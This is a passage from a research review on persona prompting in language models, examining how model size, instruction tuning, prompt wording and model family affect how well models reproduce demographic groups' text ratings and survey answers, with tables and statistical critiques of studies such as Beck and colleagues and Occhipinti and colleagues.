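| News toxicity | +3 | +6 | -2.9 | 12 / 5 |
| Gab hate speech | 0 | +5 | +0.2 | 7 / 8 |
| Twitter hate speech | -1 | +2 | -6.6 | 5 / 9 |
| Tweet stance | -1 | -2 | -2.2 | 6 / 10 |
| Climate stance | -3 | -5 | -0.1 | 5 / 9 |
| Age sentiment | +3 | +8 | +5.2 | 10 / 3 |

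Over all 119 combinations of model and dataset, adding personas lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The benefit for toxicity was limited to the better models, since ten of the 17 did worse on forum toxicity with personas than without. Only sentiment improved both on average and for most models. In the regression on majority labels, the effect of personas was also significantly better for sentiment than for each of the other three tasks, and it did not differ significantly among those three.

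Some of the weaker models gained much more than eight points, but those gains mostly don't reflect better classification. Flan-T5 3B's accuracy on age sentiment rose from 0.10 to 0.42, while its macro-F1 rose only from 0.06 to 0.13. A program that labelled every text neutral and was right 42% of the time would have a macro-F1 of 0.12. The personas probably moved the model from overusing one label to overusing another that happened to be common, which would also explain how it could change 72.3% of its labels without getting much better at the task.

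Beck and colleagues noticed a slight tendency for personas to help on datasets where human raters agreed least. The results on age sentiment and forum toxicity fit this pattern, at least for the two best models. But personas also helped both models on news toxicity, where agreement was fairly high, and hurt them on climate stance, where it was lower. With only seven datasets, these exceptions leave little evidence of a trend.

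Averaged over the datasets, personas improved Jensen-Shannon divergence for 14 of the 17 models but accuracy for only five. Some of the improvement in divergence comes merely from comparing up to five answers with one.

Personas had little effect compared with the choice of model. Without personas, average accuracy ranged from 0.22 for the smallest Dolly-V2 to 0.66 for InstructGPT. Adding them typically changed a model's average by about three percentage points, and the largest change was a fall of 13. On forum toxicity, replacing "male" with "female" also made little difference to how often a model chose each label, while changing the model made a large difference. Beck and colleagues found the same on tweet stance for liberal, independent and conservative personas. This may be because the task is to recognise which side a tweet takes, and a conservative and a liberal can often agree on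 that.

In a stricter test, models had to predict one particular person's rating from that person's profile. This test was possible only for forum toxicity and age sentiment, where the profiles are real. Personas raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.44 on toxicity and from 0.34 to 0.37 on sentiment. They raised OPT-IML 30B's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.45 on toxicity and from 0.28 to 0.32 on sentiment.

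Beck and colleagues wrote that these models beat both random guessing and always choosing the majority label, but the second comparison appears to rest on a mistake. Their table gives the majority baseline an accuracy of 0.06 on toxicity and 0.09 on sentiment, which are the shares of "extremely toxic" and "very positive" ratings. The most common labels are "not toxic" and "neutral", which make up 52% and 41% of the ratings. A program that always gave the most common label would therefore have been more accurate than both models on both datasets, with or without personas. The models do score higher than the program on macro-F1, which gives little credit for repeating one label. On toxicity, InstructGPT scores 0.26, against about 0.14 for the program. The models had therefore learned something about the ratings, but adding a profile improved their predictions very little.

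### Rewording the prompt

Beck and colleagues repeated the experiment with InstructGPT and OPT-IML 30B using three versions of the prompt. In the original, they asked how a person with the listed attributes would rate the text. In a paraphrase that began "Imagine you are a person of", they asked the model for its own rating. In the third version, they dropped the instruction and listed only the attributes, the text and the possible labels.

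The first two versions mean the same thing, yet switching between them changed as many as 35% of labels (OPT-IML on age sentiment). The bare list had a much larger effect, changing 95% of OPT-IML's labels on Twitter hate speech. It changed 91% of labels there even without personas, so personas did not cause this instability.

The effect of a persona relative to that of a paraphrase varies by model. The table shows the share of labels that changed when the most influential persona was added and the share that changed when the persona prompt was paraphrased.

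| Dataset | InstructGPT: persona added | InstructGPT: paraphrase | OPT-IML 30B: persona added | OPT-IML 30B: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum toxicity | 17.3% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| News toxicity | 8.2% | 4% | 12.9% | 14% |
| Gab hate speech | 5.5% | 2% | 9.3% | 8% |
| Twitter hate speech | 7.9% | 4% | 9.9% | 12% |
| Tweet stance | 9.6% | 8% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Climate stance | 17.1% | 12% | 14.6% | 10% |
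| Age sentiment | 36.6% | 14% | 28.5% | 35% |

For InstructGPT, the persona changed more labels than the paraphrase did on all seven datasets, but for OPT-IML, the paraphrase changed more labels on five of them. Researchers who tested only OPT-IML with one wording could easily have mistaken an effect of phrasing for an effect of demographics.

Prompt wording can also affect whether personas seem to help. With the original prompt, InstructGPT's macro-F1 on tweet stance was 0.51 without personas and 0.52 with them. Averaged over the three versions of the prompt, it was 0.38 without personas and 0.52 with them. The spread between versions was 0.19 without personas and only 0.01 with them. Personas may have helped here by adding structure to a badly underspecified prompt, rather than by representing anyone's views.

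### Size in the regressions

In the regression on label changes, model size has a coefficient of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.58). Size is on a logarithmic scale, and each one-unit increase multiplies the odds of a changed label by about 1.75. Beck and colleagues suggested that larger models have memorised more of their training data and so can use more of it when a prompt describes a person. They also acknowledged that the plotted change rates show no consistent trend with size.

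Model family also had a large effect. At the same size, the odds of a changed label were about 1.8 times as high for Flan-T5 as for Dolly-V2, but only 0.15 times as high for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure is hard to interpret because InstructGPT is almost 15 times as large as the largest Dolly-V2. The regression extends the size trend far beyond any Dolly-V2 model, predicts a very high change rate, and attributes InstructGPT's entire shortfall from that prediction to its family.

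In the regressions on accuracy, the interaction between model size and persona prompting is negative, at -0.12 for individual raters' labels and -0.08 for majority labels, so personas helped less as models grew. The tables seem to contradict this. When predicting individual raters, the three largest models, with 20, 30 and 175 billion parameters, all gained from personas on both datasets, while the smaller ones showed no consistent pattern.

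Both can be true because of how the regression divides the credit. Leaving out the terms for task and length, the effect of a persona on the log-odds of a correct label is

$$\gamma + \beta x + c_f,$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the model's size, $\beta$ is the interaction with size, and $c_f$ is an adjustment for family $f$. InstructGPT has only one size, $x_0$. If $\beta$ rises by some amount $\delta$ and InstructGPT's $c_f$ falls by $\delta x_0$, the prediction for InstructGPT stays exactly the same. Its results therefore can't help to determine $\beta$, and neither can those of Flan-UL2. Two of the three largest models have no say in the estimated effect of size.

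The remaining four families show different patterns. In Flan-T5, personas raised average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.33 at 80 million parameters and lowered it from 0.38 to 0.25 at 11 billion. In Tk-Instruct, they lowered it from 0.52 to 0.46 at the smallest size and raised it from 0.35 to 0.37 at the largest. OPT-IML gained slightly more at 30 billion than at 1.3 billion, and all three sizes of Dolly-V2 lost between three and five points. The regression fits one slope to all of these results. For majority labels, that slope is negative, probably because the effect of personas falls so steeply with size in Flan-T5, and it describes Tk-Instruct and OPT-IML poorly.

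A negative slope means that, within a model family, the benefit of a persona shrinks or its harm grows with size, not that large models lose accuracy. The gains of the largest models appear instead in the family terms, where InstructGPT and OPT-IML have the highest estimates for majority labels and Flan-T5 has the lowest.

We cannot tell from the study's design whether InstructGPT did well because of its size, its training with human feedback, or the way its answers were collected. It was the only closed model, so only its labels came from generated text. Comparisons by size are also slightly complicated because Beck and colleagues ran the open models above 3 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. The 3-billion and 11-billion versions of Flan-T5 therefore differ in precision as well as parameter count.

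The narrow confidence intervals are misleading as well. The regression on majority labels uses about 238,000 predictions, but size varies only between the 17 models, and no term accounts for each model's peculiarities. Adding a thousand texts would narrow the interval without adding evidence about the effect of size, which would require more models.

### How far the results reach

The most serious limit on interpreting the accuracy figures is that, in five of the seven datasets, the personas use borrowed profiles of people who never rated the texts. For Twitter hate speech, the reference labels came from experts such as feminist and anti-racism activists, and the model had to match those labels while answering as, for example, a conservative man with a high-school education. A drop in accuracy there could mean that the model imitated the persona well.

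The gains are just as hard to interpret. OPT-IML 30B improved by six points on news toxicity and five on Gab hate speech when given profiles unrelated to the raters. Beck and colleagues call such improvements notable, but they suggest that some of the benefit comes from something other than representing the right people, perhaps just a longer and more specific prompt. Shuffling the real profiles between texts in the forum-toxicity and age-sentiment data would test this directly. If accuracy rose as much with the wrong profiles as with the right ones, the content of the profiles could not be the reason.

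The precedent for borrowing profiles was *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), whose models predicted how much annotators would disagree about a text. Varying the demographics of invented raters helped to separate controversy in the text from differences between the people reading it. The invented raters didn't have to match the real ones for that purpose, but they do when a persona's answer is scored against a real rater's label.

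Sentiment, the task with the clearest benefit, was tested on only one dataset, which covers a narrow subject. *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) studied how software scores text about ageing, using posts from a community of older bloggers and tweets containing "old" or "young". Across 15 sentiment tools, a sentence was 66% more likely to score as positive when "young" replaced "old". The dataset also has the lowest agreement between raters and is one of the two with real profiles. Any of these features might explain why personas helped, so the result is weak evidence that they would help with sentiment analysis of, say, product reviews.

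Some models had already been trained on the tasks. Tk-Instruct's training data included 40 datasets on toxic language, and Beck and colleagues attribute its good performance on news toxicity to that dataset probably being one of them. Its two smallest versions reached an accuracy of 0.90, against 0.76 for InstructGPT. But their macro-F1 scores were 0.48 and 0.49, well below InstructGPT's 0.59 and barely above the 0.47 for giving every comment the most common label, which would be right 90% of the time. If Tk-Instruct was trained on this dataset, it seems to have learned which label was common but not much about which comments were toxic. Prior exposure still makes model families hard to compare, because OpenAI has not disclosed InstructGPT's training data.

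The personas represent a narrow range of people. All the profiles in six of the datasets come from US residents whom Kumar and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Beck and colleagues dropped any comment that had a rater who had withheld an attribute, chosen "other" or selected more than one race, which cut the pool from 107,620 comments to 55,364. Of the 5,000 profiles in the final sample, about 78% were White, 131 were Hispanic and 28 were nonbinary. The racial categories, the education levels and the choice between liberal, conservative and independent are all American. Every text is in English, and no persona mentions another country or culture.

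## Model size and instruction tuning

The alignment score $s$ measures how closely a model matches people, and the conditioning effect $\Delta s$ measures how much adding a persona changes that match. Larger models can do better on one measure without doing better on the other. For example, a model that scored 0.90 against every group, with or without a persona, would be accurate but would gain nothing from personas. Beck and colleagues' comparison of older models could not separate the effect of size from that of developer on either measure, because the largest model was also the only one from its developer. Newer studies use model families that come in several sizes, often with both a base and an instruction-tuned version of each.

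### Larger models match people better

Occhipinti and colleagues tested five model families: Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70), Ministral 3 (8 and 14), OLMo 3 (7 and 32) and Qwen 3 (8, 14 and 32). They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen 3 32B, which exists only in tuned form. The models rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, the politeness of 3,718 workplace emails and the intimacy of 1,992 tweets. Occhipinti and colleagues compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, about six per text.

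Among the 12 tuned models, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated with the alignment score at r = 0.85. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.96, but even the low end would be a substantial correlation.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found the same trend in a much wider comparison. They put 45 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, through 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments. Their score compares a model's error with that of a flat prediction, $U$:

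$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TVD(P,Q)}{TVD(P,U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $TVD$ is the total variation distance. In practice, the denominator is averaged over each dataset. A perfect model scores 100 and a uniform prediction scores 0. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters brought a similar gain. The tuned Qwen2.5 models scored -12 at 3 billion parameters, 24 at 32 billion and 28 at 72 billion.

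Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than assuming that people choose at random. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 41. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that size matters partly because larger models contain more knowledge.

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by testing 85 base models that shared an architecture and a source of training text. The models had 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters and were trained with different amounts of computation. Each predicted World Values Survey answers for groups defined by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence.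 Training computation explained 85% of the variation in error. This is good evidence that scale itself helps, although scale here means more parameters and more training text together.

The benefit is less dependable for some countries. Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 public base models with up to 70 billion parameters and measured how well general benchmark scores predicted their fit to each country. The scores explained 60% of the variation between models for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. They generally predicted fit better for countries whose cities appeared more often in a sample of web training text.

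Ziems and colleagues nevertheless estimate that, for Myanmar, 83 times more computation could bring the best model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.48 to about zero. In their calculation, the divergence falls by a fixed 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computation. But under the power law they set out earlier in the paper, with a slope of -0.25, 83 times more computation would divide the divergence by about three, to 0.16, and no amount of computation would bring it to zero.

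### Larger models do not gain more from a persona

Every prompt in the World Values Survey test described a group, so the improvement with scale could come from better prediction of people's answers in general. Separating that from the effect of the persona requires a baseline without a persona, which Occhipinti and colleagues had. Across their 23 models, the correlation between log size and $\Delta s$ was 0.016. The largest gains came from the base versions of Qwen 3 8B (+0.041) and 14B (+0.044), which are much smaller than the largest models tested.

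With 23 models, a correlation of 0.016 is compatible with true values from about -0.40 to 0.42, so it does not prove that size has no effect. It also covers both base and tuned models, whereas the 0.85 comes from tuned models alone. Still, the data contain no evidence that the strong trend in accuracy also holds for personas.

Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to be wrong. A model can misjudge the text, which puts it off for every group, or it can miss how one group differs from the rest. For average ratings, the distinction takes a line of algebra. Let $m$ be the model's average rating without a persona, $\mu$ the average of all the human raters, $d_g$ the difference between group $g$ and that average, and $\delta_g$ the shift that the persona causes. The model's error for the group is

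$$(m - \mu) + (\delta_g - d_g).$$

A better model has a smaller first term, which raises its score against every group. The second term is zero when the persona is faithful, and a model could become very good at rating politeness without bringing that term any closer to zero.

Hu and colleagues also found that even strong models had trouble predicting group differences. Five leading models of early 2025 were all less accurate, relative to a flat prediction, when predicting a named group's answers than when predicting the whole population's answers to the same questions. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. It also varied by type of group, from 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice to 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups disagreed, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

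### Personas help base models more than tuned ones

In the experiments of Occhipinti and colleagues, adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Of the 12 tuned models, it improved five, left two unchanged and made five worse. Without a persona, the tuned models were already 0.077 ahead of the base models, several times what the base models gained, so base models are still not the better choice for rating text.

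In the tuned models, personas had an average effect close to zero. They moved the models closer to White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but further from women, Asian people, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people ($\Delta s = -0.033$). In base models, the effect was positive for every group.

Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where the tuned models' $\Delta s$ was -0.074 for Black raters and -0.035 for Asian raters and for women. The largest effect in the study was -0.087, for Black women. On a five-point scale, a loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from the group's answers. On intimacy, only the Black persona was reliably harmful (-0.018). No minority persona was reliably harmful on politeness.

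Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups. The results for race fit this summary well, but those for education don't, since people with graduate degrees lost and people with a high-school education gained.

### Exaggeration and a general push

Black raters gave offensiveness ratings 0.052 above the overall human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Black persona raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times the real difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, yet the woman persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters' ratings were 0.027 below the average, but the Asian persona raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.029. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas activate a stereotype of the group rather than its actual judgments.

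Stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. Personas also shifted ratings in a direction that had little to do with the group, and whether this improved alignment depended on the model's ratings without a persona. For politeness, those ratings averaged 0.38, against 0.58 for the human raters, so almost any upward shift was an improvement. Larger upward shifts went with larger gains in alignment (r = 0.75), though only five of 11 personas moved the models in the direction in which the group actually differed. For offensiveness, larger upward shifts went with larger losses in alignment (r = -0.93).

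A persona can lower the alignment score even when it reproduces a group difference exactly. Suppose a model rates comments 0.10 above the human average, and Black raters rate them 0.052 above it. Without the persona, the model's ratings are 0.048 too high for Black raters. If the persona adds 0.052, they are 0.10 too high, and $\Delta s$ is likely to be negative.

Comparing two personas removes any push that they share. The table does this for race, using the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report.

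| Difference in mean rating | Human raters | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | -0.032 | -0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | -0.026 | -0.007 | -0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
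| Intimacy, Asian minus White | -0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

Base and tuned models got the direction of the group difference right in the same four rows and wrong in the same two. On offensiveness, the base models reproduced the gap between Black and White raters almost exactly, while the tuned models exaggerated it. On politeness, the Asian persona seemed to push tuned models the wrong way, but its ratings were below the White persona's by nearly the right amount. Tuning changed the size of the differences and the overall shift in ratings that came with them, but it does not seem to have removed knowledge of how the groups differ. These are averages over many models and texts, and some of the human differences are small enough that a different set of raters might reverse them.

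### How well the group results hold up

Base models spread their probability more widely than tuned models, so a difference in $\Delta s$ between them could be an effect of spread. This is unlikely, because the difference also appears in mode accuracy, which ignores spread. By that measure, the base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032, while the tuned models stayed near zero. Redrawing the raters and models at random also left the loss for Black raters below zero, with a 95% interval of -0.048 to -0.020.

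Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with the persona written as an interview, in which the model states its own race or age in the first person. The base models' results hardly changed. The tuned models did worse, and the effect of a persona became negative for all 16 single-attribute groups, including White people and men. The harm to minority groups therefore appeared with both wordings, but the interview wording eliminated the help for majority groups.

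Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model nearly isolates the effect of tuning, but the tuned models received the prompt in their chat format and the base models received it as plain text. Developers' tuning also combines several stages, and the comparison can't show which of them matters. All three tasks are in English and come from one collection of public datasets. Some models may have seen the ratings in training, and if larger models memorised more of them, memorisation would explain part of the trend with size. Minority groups, which have the most worrying results, also have the least certain reference distributions because they have the fewest raters per text.

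### Tuned models describe disagreement better than they enact it

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and found that the benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions tuning lowered the score. The correlation between disagreement and gain was -0.94, although they calculated it from groups of questions, which smooths out most of the variation between individual questions. They estimated that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction following, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing the models' answers.

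How the model is asked matters at least as much. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both often called simulation. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each option. The study tested three pairs of models on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey, for the US public and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average earth mover's distance from the human answers, where lower is better and a flat prediction scores 0.582.

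| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at answering as people (emulation), and tuned models were as good or better at describing a population (estimation). Two of the three tuned models were worse than a flat prediction at emulation, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes output more varied. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all, 0.267.

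The effect of size also seems to depend on the task. From the 7-billion to the 32-billion OLMo, estimation improved a lot, but emulation became slightly worse in both the base and the tuned versions. Two sizes are weak evidence, and the larger tuned model came from a later release, OLMo 3.1. In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state percentages, so the upward trend they found for those models is in estimation and may not apply to a study that has a model play a thousand respondents. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that asking hosted models to forecast a country's answers worked better than role-play in three of four cases.

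Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups in the emulated answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart the six groups were in the human data and in the models' answers. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and tuned models roughly doubled them. Base models also better reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

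### Overconfidence can be corrected

A stronger response to personas is no reason to choose a model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's preference between two answers changed when a single persona attribute was altered, in seven model families at 7 to 9 billion parameters. After tuning, the average effect was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as in the base model, depending on the family. The change also varied within models. In OLMo 3, the first stage of tuning amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks.

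Zhou and colleagues then compared models with real US survey answers. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas matched people's answers less closely, and the more responsive version was always a tuned one. For Qwen2.5, choosing the more responsive version raised cross-entropy by as much as 1.41.

Nearly all of this extra cross-entropy came from overconfidence. Calibration corrects overconfidence by dividing a model's log-probabilities by a number $T$ and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. With $T = 4$, an answer split of 99% to 1% becomes about 76% to 24%. Zhou and colleagues used human answers to choose one $T$ for each model, which reduced the extra cross-entropy to at most 0.005 in every comparison. Choosing $T$ from human answers to 32 questions worked almost as well as using answers to 84.

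Calibration can't change which of two groups a model predicts is more likely to give an answer. The instruction-tuned models predicted this correctly only 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Base models did about as well, at 54 to 70%, and tuning made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, where it helped. The persona comparison in the rating data also showed that tuning changed the size of group differences more than their direction.

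### How tuning could make a model harder to steer

Tuning with human feedback rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. If training reaches the best solution, the odds between answers $a$ and $b$ become

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\, e^{\beta (r_a - r_b)},$$

where $r$ is the reward for each answer and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model is evenly split and the reward for $a$ is higher by just 0.1. At $\beta = 10$ the tuned model gives $a$ 73% of the probability, and at $\beta = 50$ it gives it 99.3%. A slight preference among the people who supplied the feedback can become near-certainty in the model.

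This explains narrow default answers but not why a persona would fail to override them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested that by training copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. They did 12 runs per model, one for each end of six dimensions. At intervals they checked which action the model chose by default and whether it could follow an instruction to answer according to either end.

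The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering for the other side when told to, even on topics left out of the training. This decline came later in free text, and some models that could no longer pick the opposing answer could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues asked whether steering failed because the models refused or because they had lost the ability to follow it. They gave the models a description of a value and asked which of two actions expressed it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models failed this test too, and refusal accounted for only a small share of failures. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability and mostly preserved the new default. A developer could therefore, in principle, restore steerability while keeping a narrow default.

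The training in this experiment was far more one-sided than any developer's, so the results show what tuning can do, but not necessarily what it did to released models. In fact, the models were highly steerable before this training. Their instructions also stated which value to follow, whereas a demographic persona requires the model to infer a group's values, which is harder.

*Reward Model Perspectives* suggests another possible cause. Adding a demographic persona to the prompts of reward models, which score answers during tuning, had almost no significant effect on which opinions they scored higher. If the persona barely changes the scores, tuning does little to encourage different answers for different groups. None of these studies tested that link directly.

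### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation without adding parameters. So far, this has done little to improve simulation. Hu and colleagues found that a high reasoning setting raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0, while reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3's. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation is a poor match for how people answer, since they often use quick rules of thumb.

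Those models are now old, but a newer result is similar. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2026 Pew Research Center test in which low, medium and high reasoning settings matched people's survey answers about equally well.

### Why a product series is not a test of size

Rystrøm and colleagues found that cultural alignment rose with language ability in Google's Gemma family but not consistently in OpenAI's series. They used models from 2022 to 2024, so other changes between models could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

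Each model was asked in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese to imagine surveying ten people on a topic, such as abortion, and to write their replies. The prompts named no country and used the language as the cue. The share of replies in favour was then correlated, across topics, with the share in the World Values Survey. The highest correlations were only about 0.4. For the OpenAI models, the coefficient for language ability was 0.11 in English, 0.09 in Portuguese, 0.01 in Danish and -0.19 in Dutch, and only the English and Dutch figures were statistically significant.

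The three OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published their sizes, and the training data, the tuning and the way the models split text into tokens could all change between releases. OpenAI also developed them for different commercial aims, such as lower cost. If greater size improved a model's match with Dutch opinion but tuning undid the gain, the results would not show that size had helped.

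Gemma is a better test, but its models differ in training as well as size. Google trained the 2-billion and 9-billion models by distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the output of a more capable one, and trained the 27-billion model without it. The smaller models may therefore perform better than their size would suggest, or reproduce opinions from the more capable model's output. Each family also has only three models, so every slope is estimated from three levels of ability.

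Self-consistency was the better predictor of alignment, with a coefficient of 0.62. This is partly because random variation in a model's answers lowers their correlation with anything else. The standard formula multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the answers' reliability. If two sets of a model's answers correlate at only 0.25, a model whose underlying opinions matched a country's perfectly would therefore show a correlation of about 0.5 at most. If larger models' answers vary less at random, that alone could make measured alignment rise with size.

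### Formats, precision and settings

Small models often fail to give a usable answer, and how researchers handle these failures can create an apparent trend with model size. Rystrøm and colleagues collected 300 responses for each combination of model and language, but 111 to 299 remained per combination after they removed those in the wrong format or language. They dropped Llama and Mistral models because these did not follow the instructions or kept replying in English. Excluding failures inflates a weak model's score if its usable answers are also its better ones. Counting failures as errors would make the score depend on how well the model follows the format as well as on what it knows about people.

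The same problem affects comparisons of base and tuned models. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but asked tuned models to write out percentages, because each method worked best for that type of model. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored -21, below its base version. Tuning may have damaged the model's representation of human opinion, or a model this small may be bad at writing a sensible list of percentages.

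Numerical precision can also vary with model size, because researchers have most reason to quantise their largest models. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits so that a model fits in less memory. The rounding this causes may erase small persona effects. When Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute within a long personal profile, the effect in base models was only 2 to 10% as large as when the attribute appeared alone. Rerunning Qwen2.5 with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers changed some of those results, and quantised models often use only four bits.

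Open and closed models compared in the same study can differ in numerical precision and sampling settings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran open models through Ollama, a program for running models locally whose standard downloads are usually quantised, meaning stored at lower precision. It set their temperature to 0, so that a model always gives its most probable answer, but queried GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at their providers' default temperatures, which let the answers vary. The closed models are probably also much larger, so a gap between the two groups could come from size, precision or sampling.

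## Model family and developer

Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B are almost the same size, but they simulate the same people differently. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. On every survey, the answers from Gemma's simulated people were more tightly linked across unrelated subjects than the answers from Qwen's. (The sizes match less well than the names suggest, because Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token.)

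Both models, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated people who were too predictable. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every statistic, but this may not be an OpenAI trait. It also answered all of a person's questions in a single call, so it could make each answer fit the ones before it.

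Beck and colleagues had already found a large effect of model family in older models. But family combines several causes, including pretraining data, later tuning, default views and refusal behavior, and outsiders can seldom vary one without the others.

### Possible causes

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein, 2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics covering 12 countries. On country-specific topics, the models' knowledge reflected English sources more than sources in the local language. This is direct evidence about the models' knowledge, but applying it to the opinions they give an Egyptian or Thai persona requires a further inference.

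*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) makes a similar inference. The study tested whether four models' persona answers were more like those of a group's own members or those of outsiders imitating them. On one set of questions, answers for a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons, and answers for a non-binary person were in 16 of 24. The paper suggests that because web text seldom records who wrote it, a model learns about a much-discussed group largely from what other people say about it. The study did not test this explanation by altering the training text.

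Pretraining may explain models' shared errors better than it explains their differences. Santurkar and colleagues tested base models from two developers and found that they all leaned towards much the same groups.

There is better experimental evidence for the effect of post-training, the tuning done after pretraining. Dierking and colleagues showed experimentally that tuning alone can make a model harder to steer. But nobody outside the companies can apply Anthropic's tuning to OpenAI's pretrained model, so when Claude and GPT give different results for a persona, attributing the difference to tuning is still a guess, even if it is a good one.

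A model can also lean the same way across all personas. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude and Llama voted in place of real American voters. Llama leaned too far towards the Republican candidate in 2012 and 2016, so it gave most racial groups too few Democratic votes. Claude did not significantly misrepresent any racial group in 2016. Much of Llama's error for any one group was a shift that applied to nearly everyone, and its source is unknown.

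Refusals and malformed answers can also make models appear to differ. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared Mistral, Terra and DeepSeek models with European survey data. With one way of collecting answers, DeepSeek's estimate of the gap between younger and older people in France was off by only 0.06, but its estimates of the two groups' averages were off by 0.69. The two large errors were in the same direction, so they cancelled out in the gap. DeepSeek's estimates from this method also relied on groups with few valid answers, so its small error on the age gap is poor evidence that it represents loneliness better than the other two.

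Some differences between models reflect how answer options are ordered and labelled rather than the views those options express. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 39 models and found that they favoured certain option positions and labels. Adjusting for these biases removed the variation between models.

### Worse than the survey average

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave three leading models personas that varied by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto compared the models' answers with those of the same groups in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

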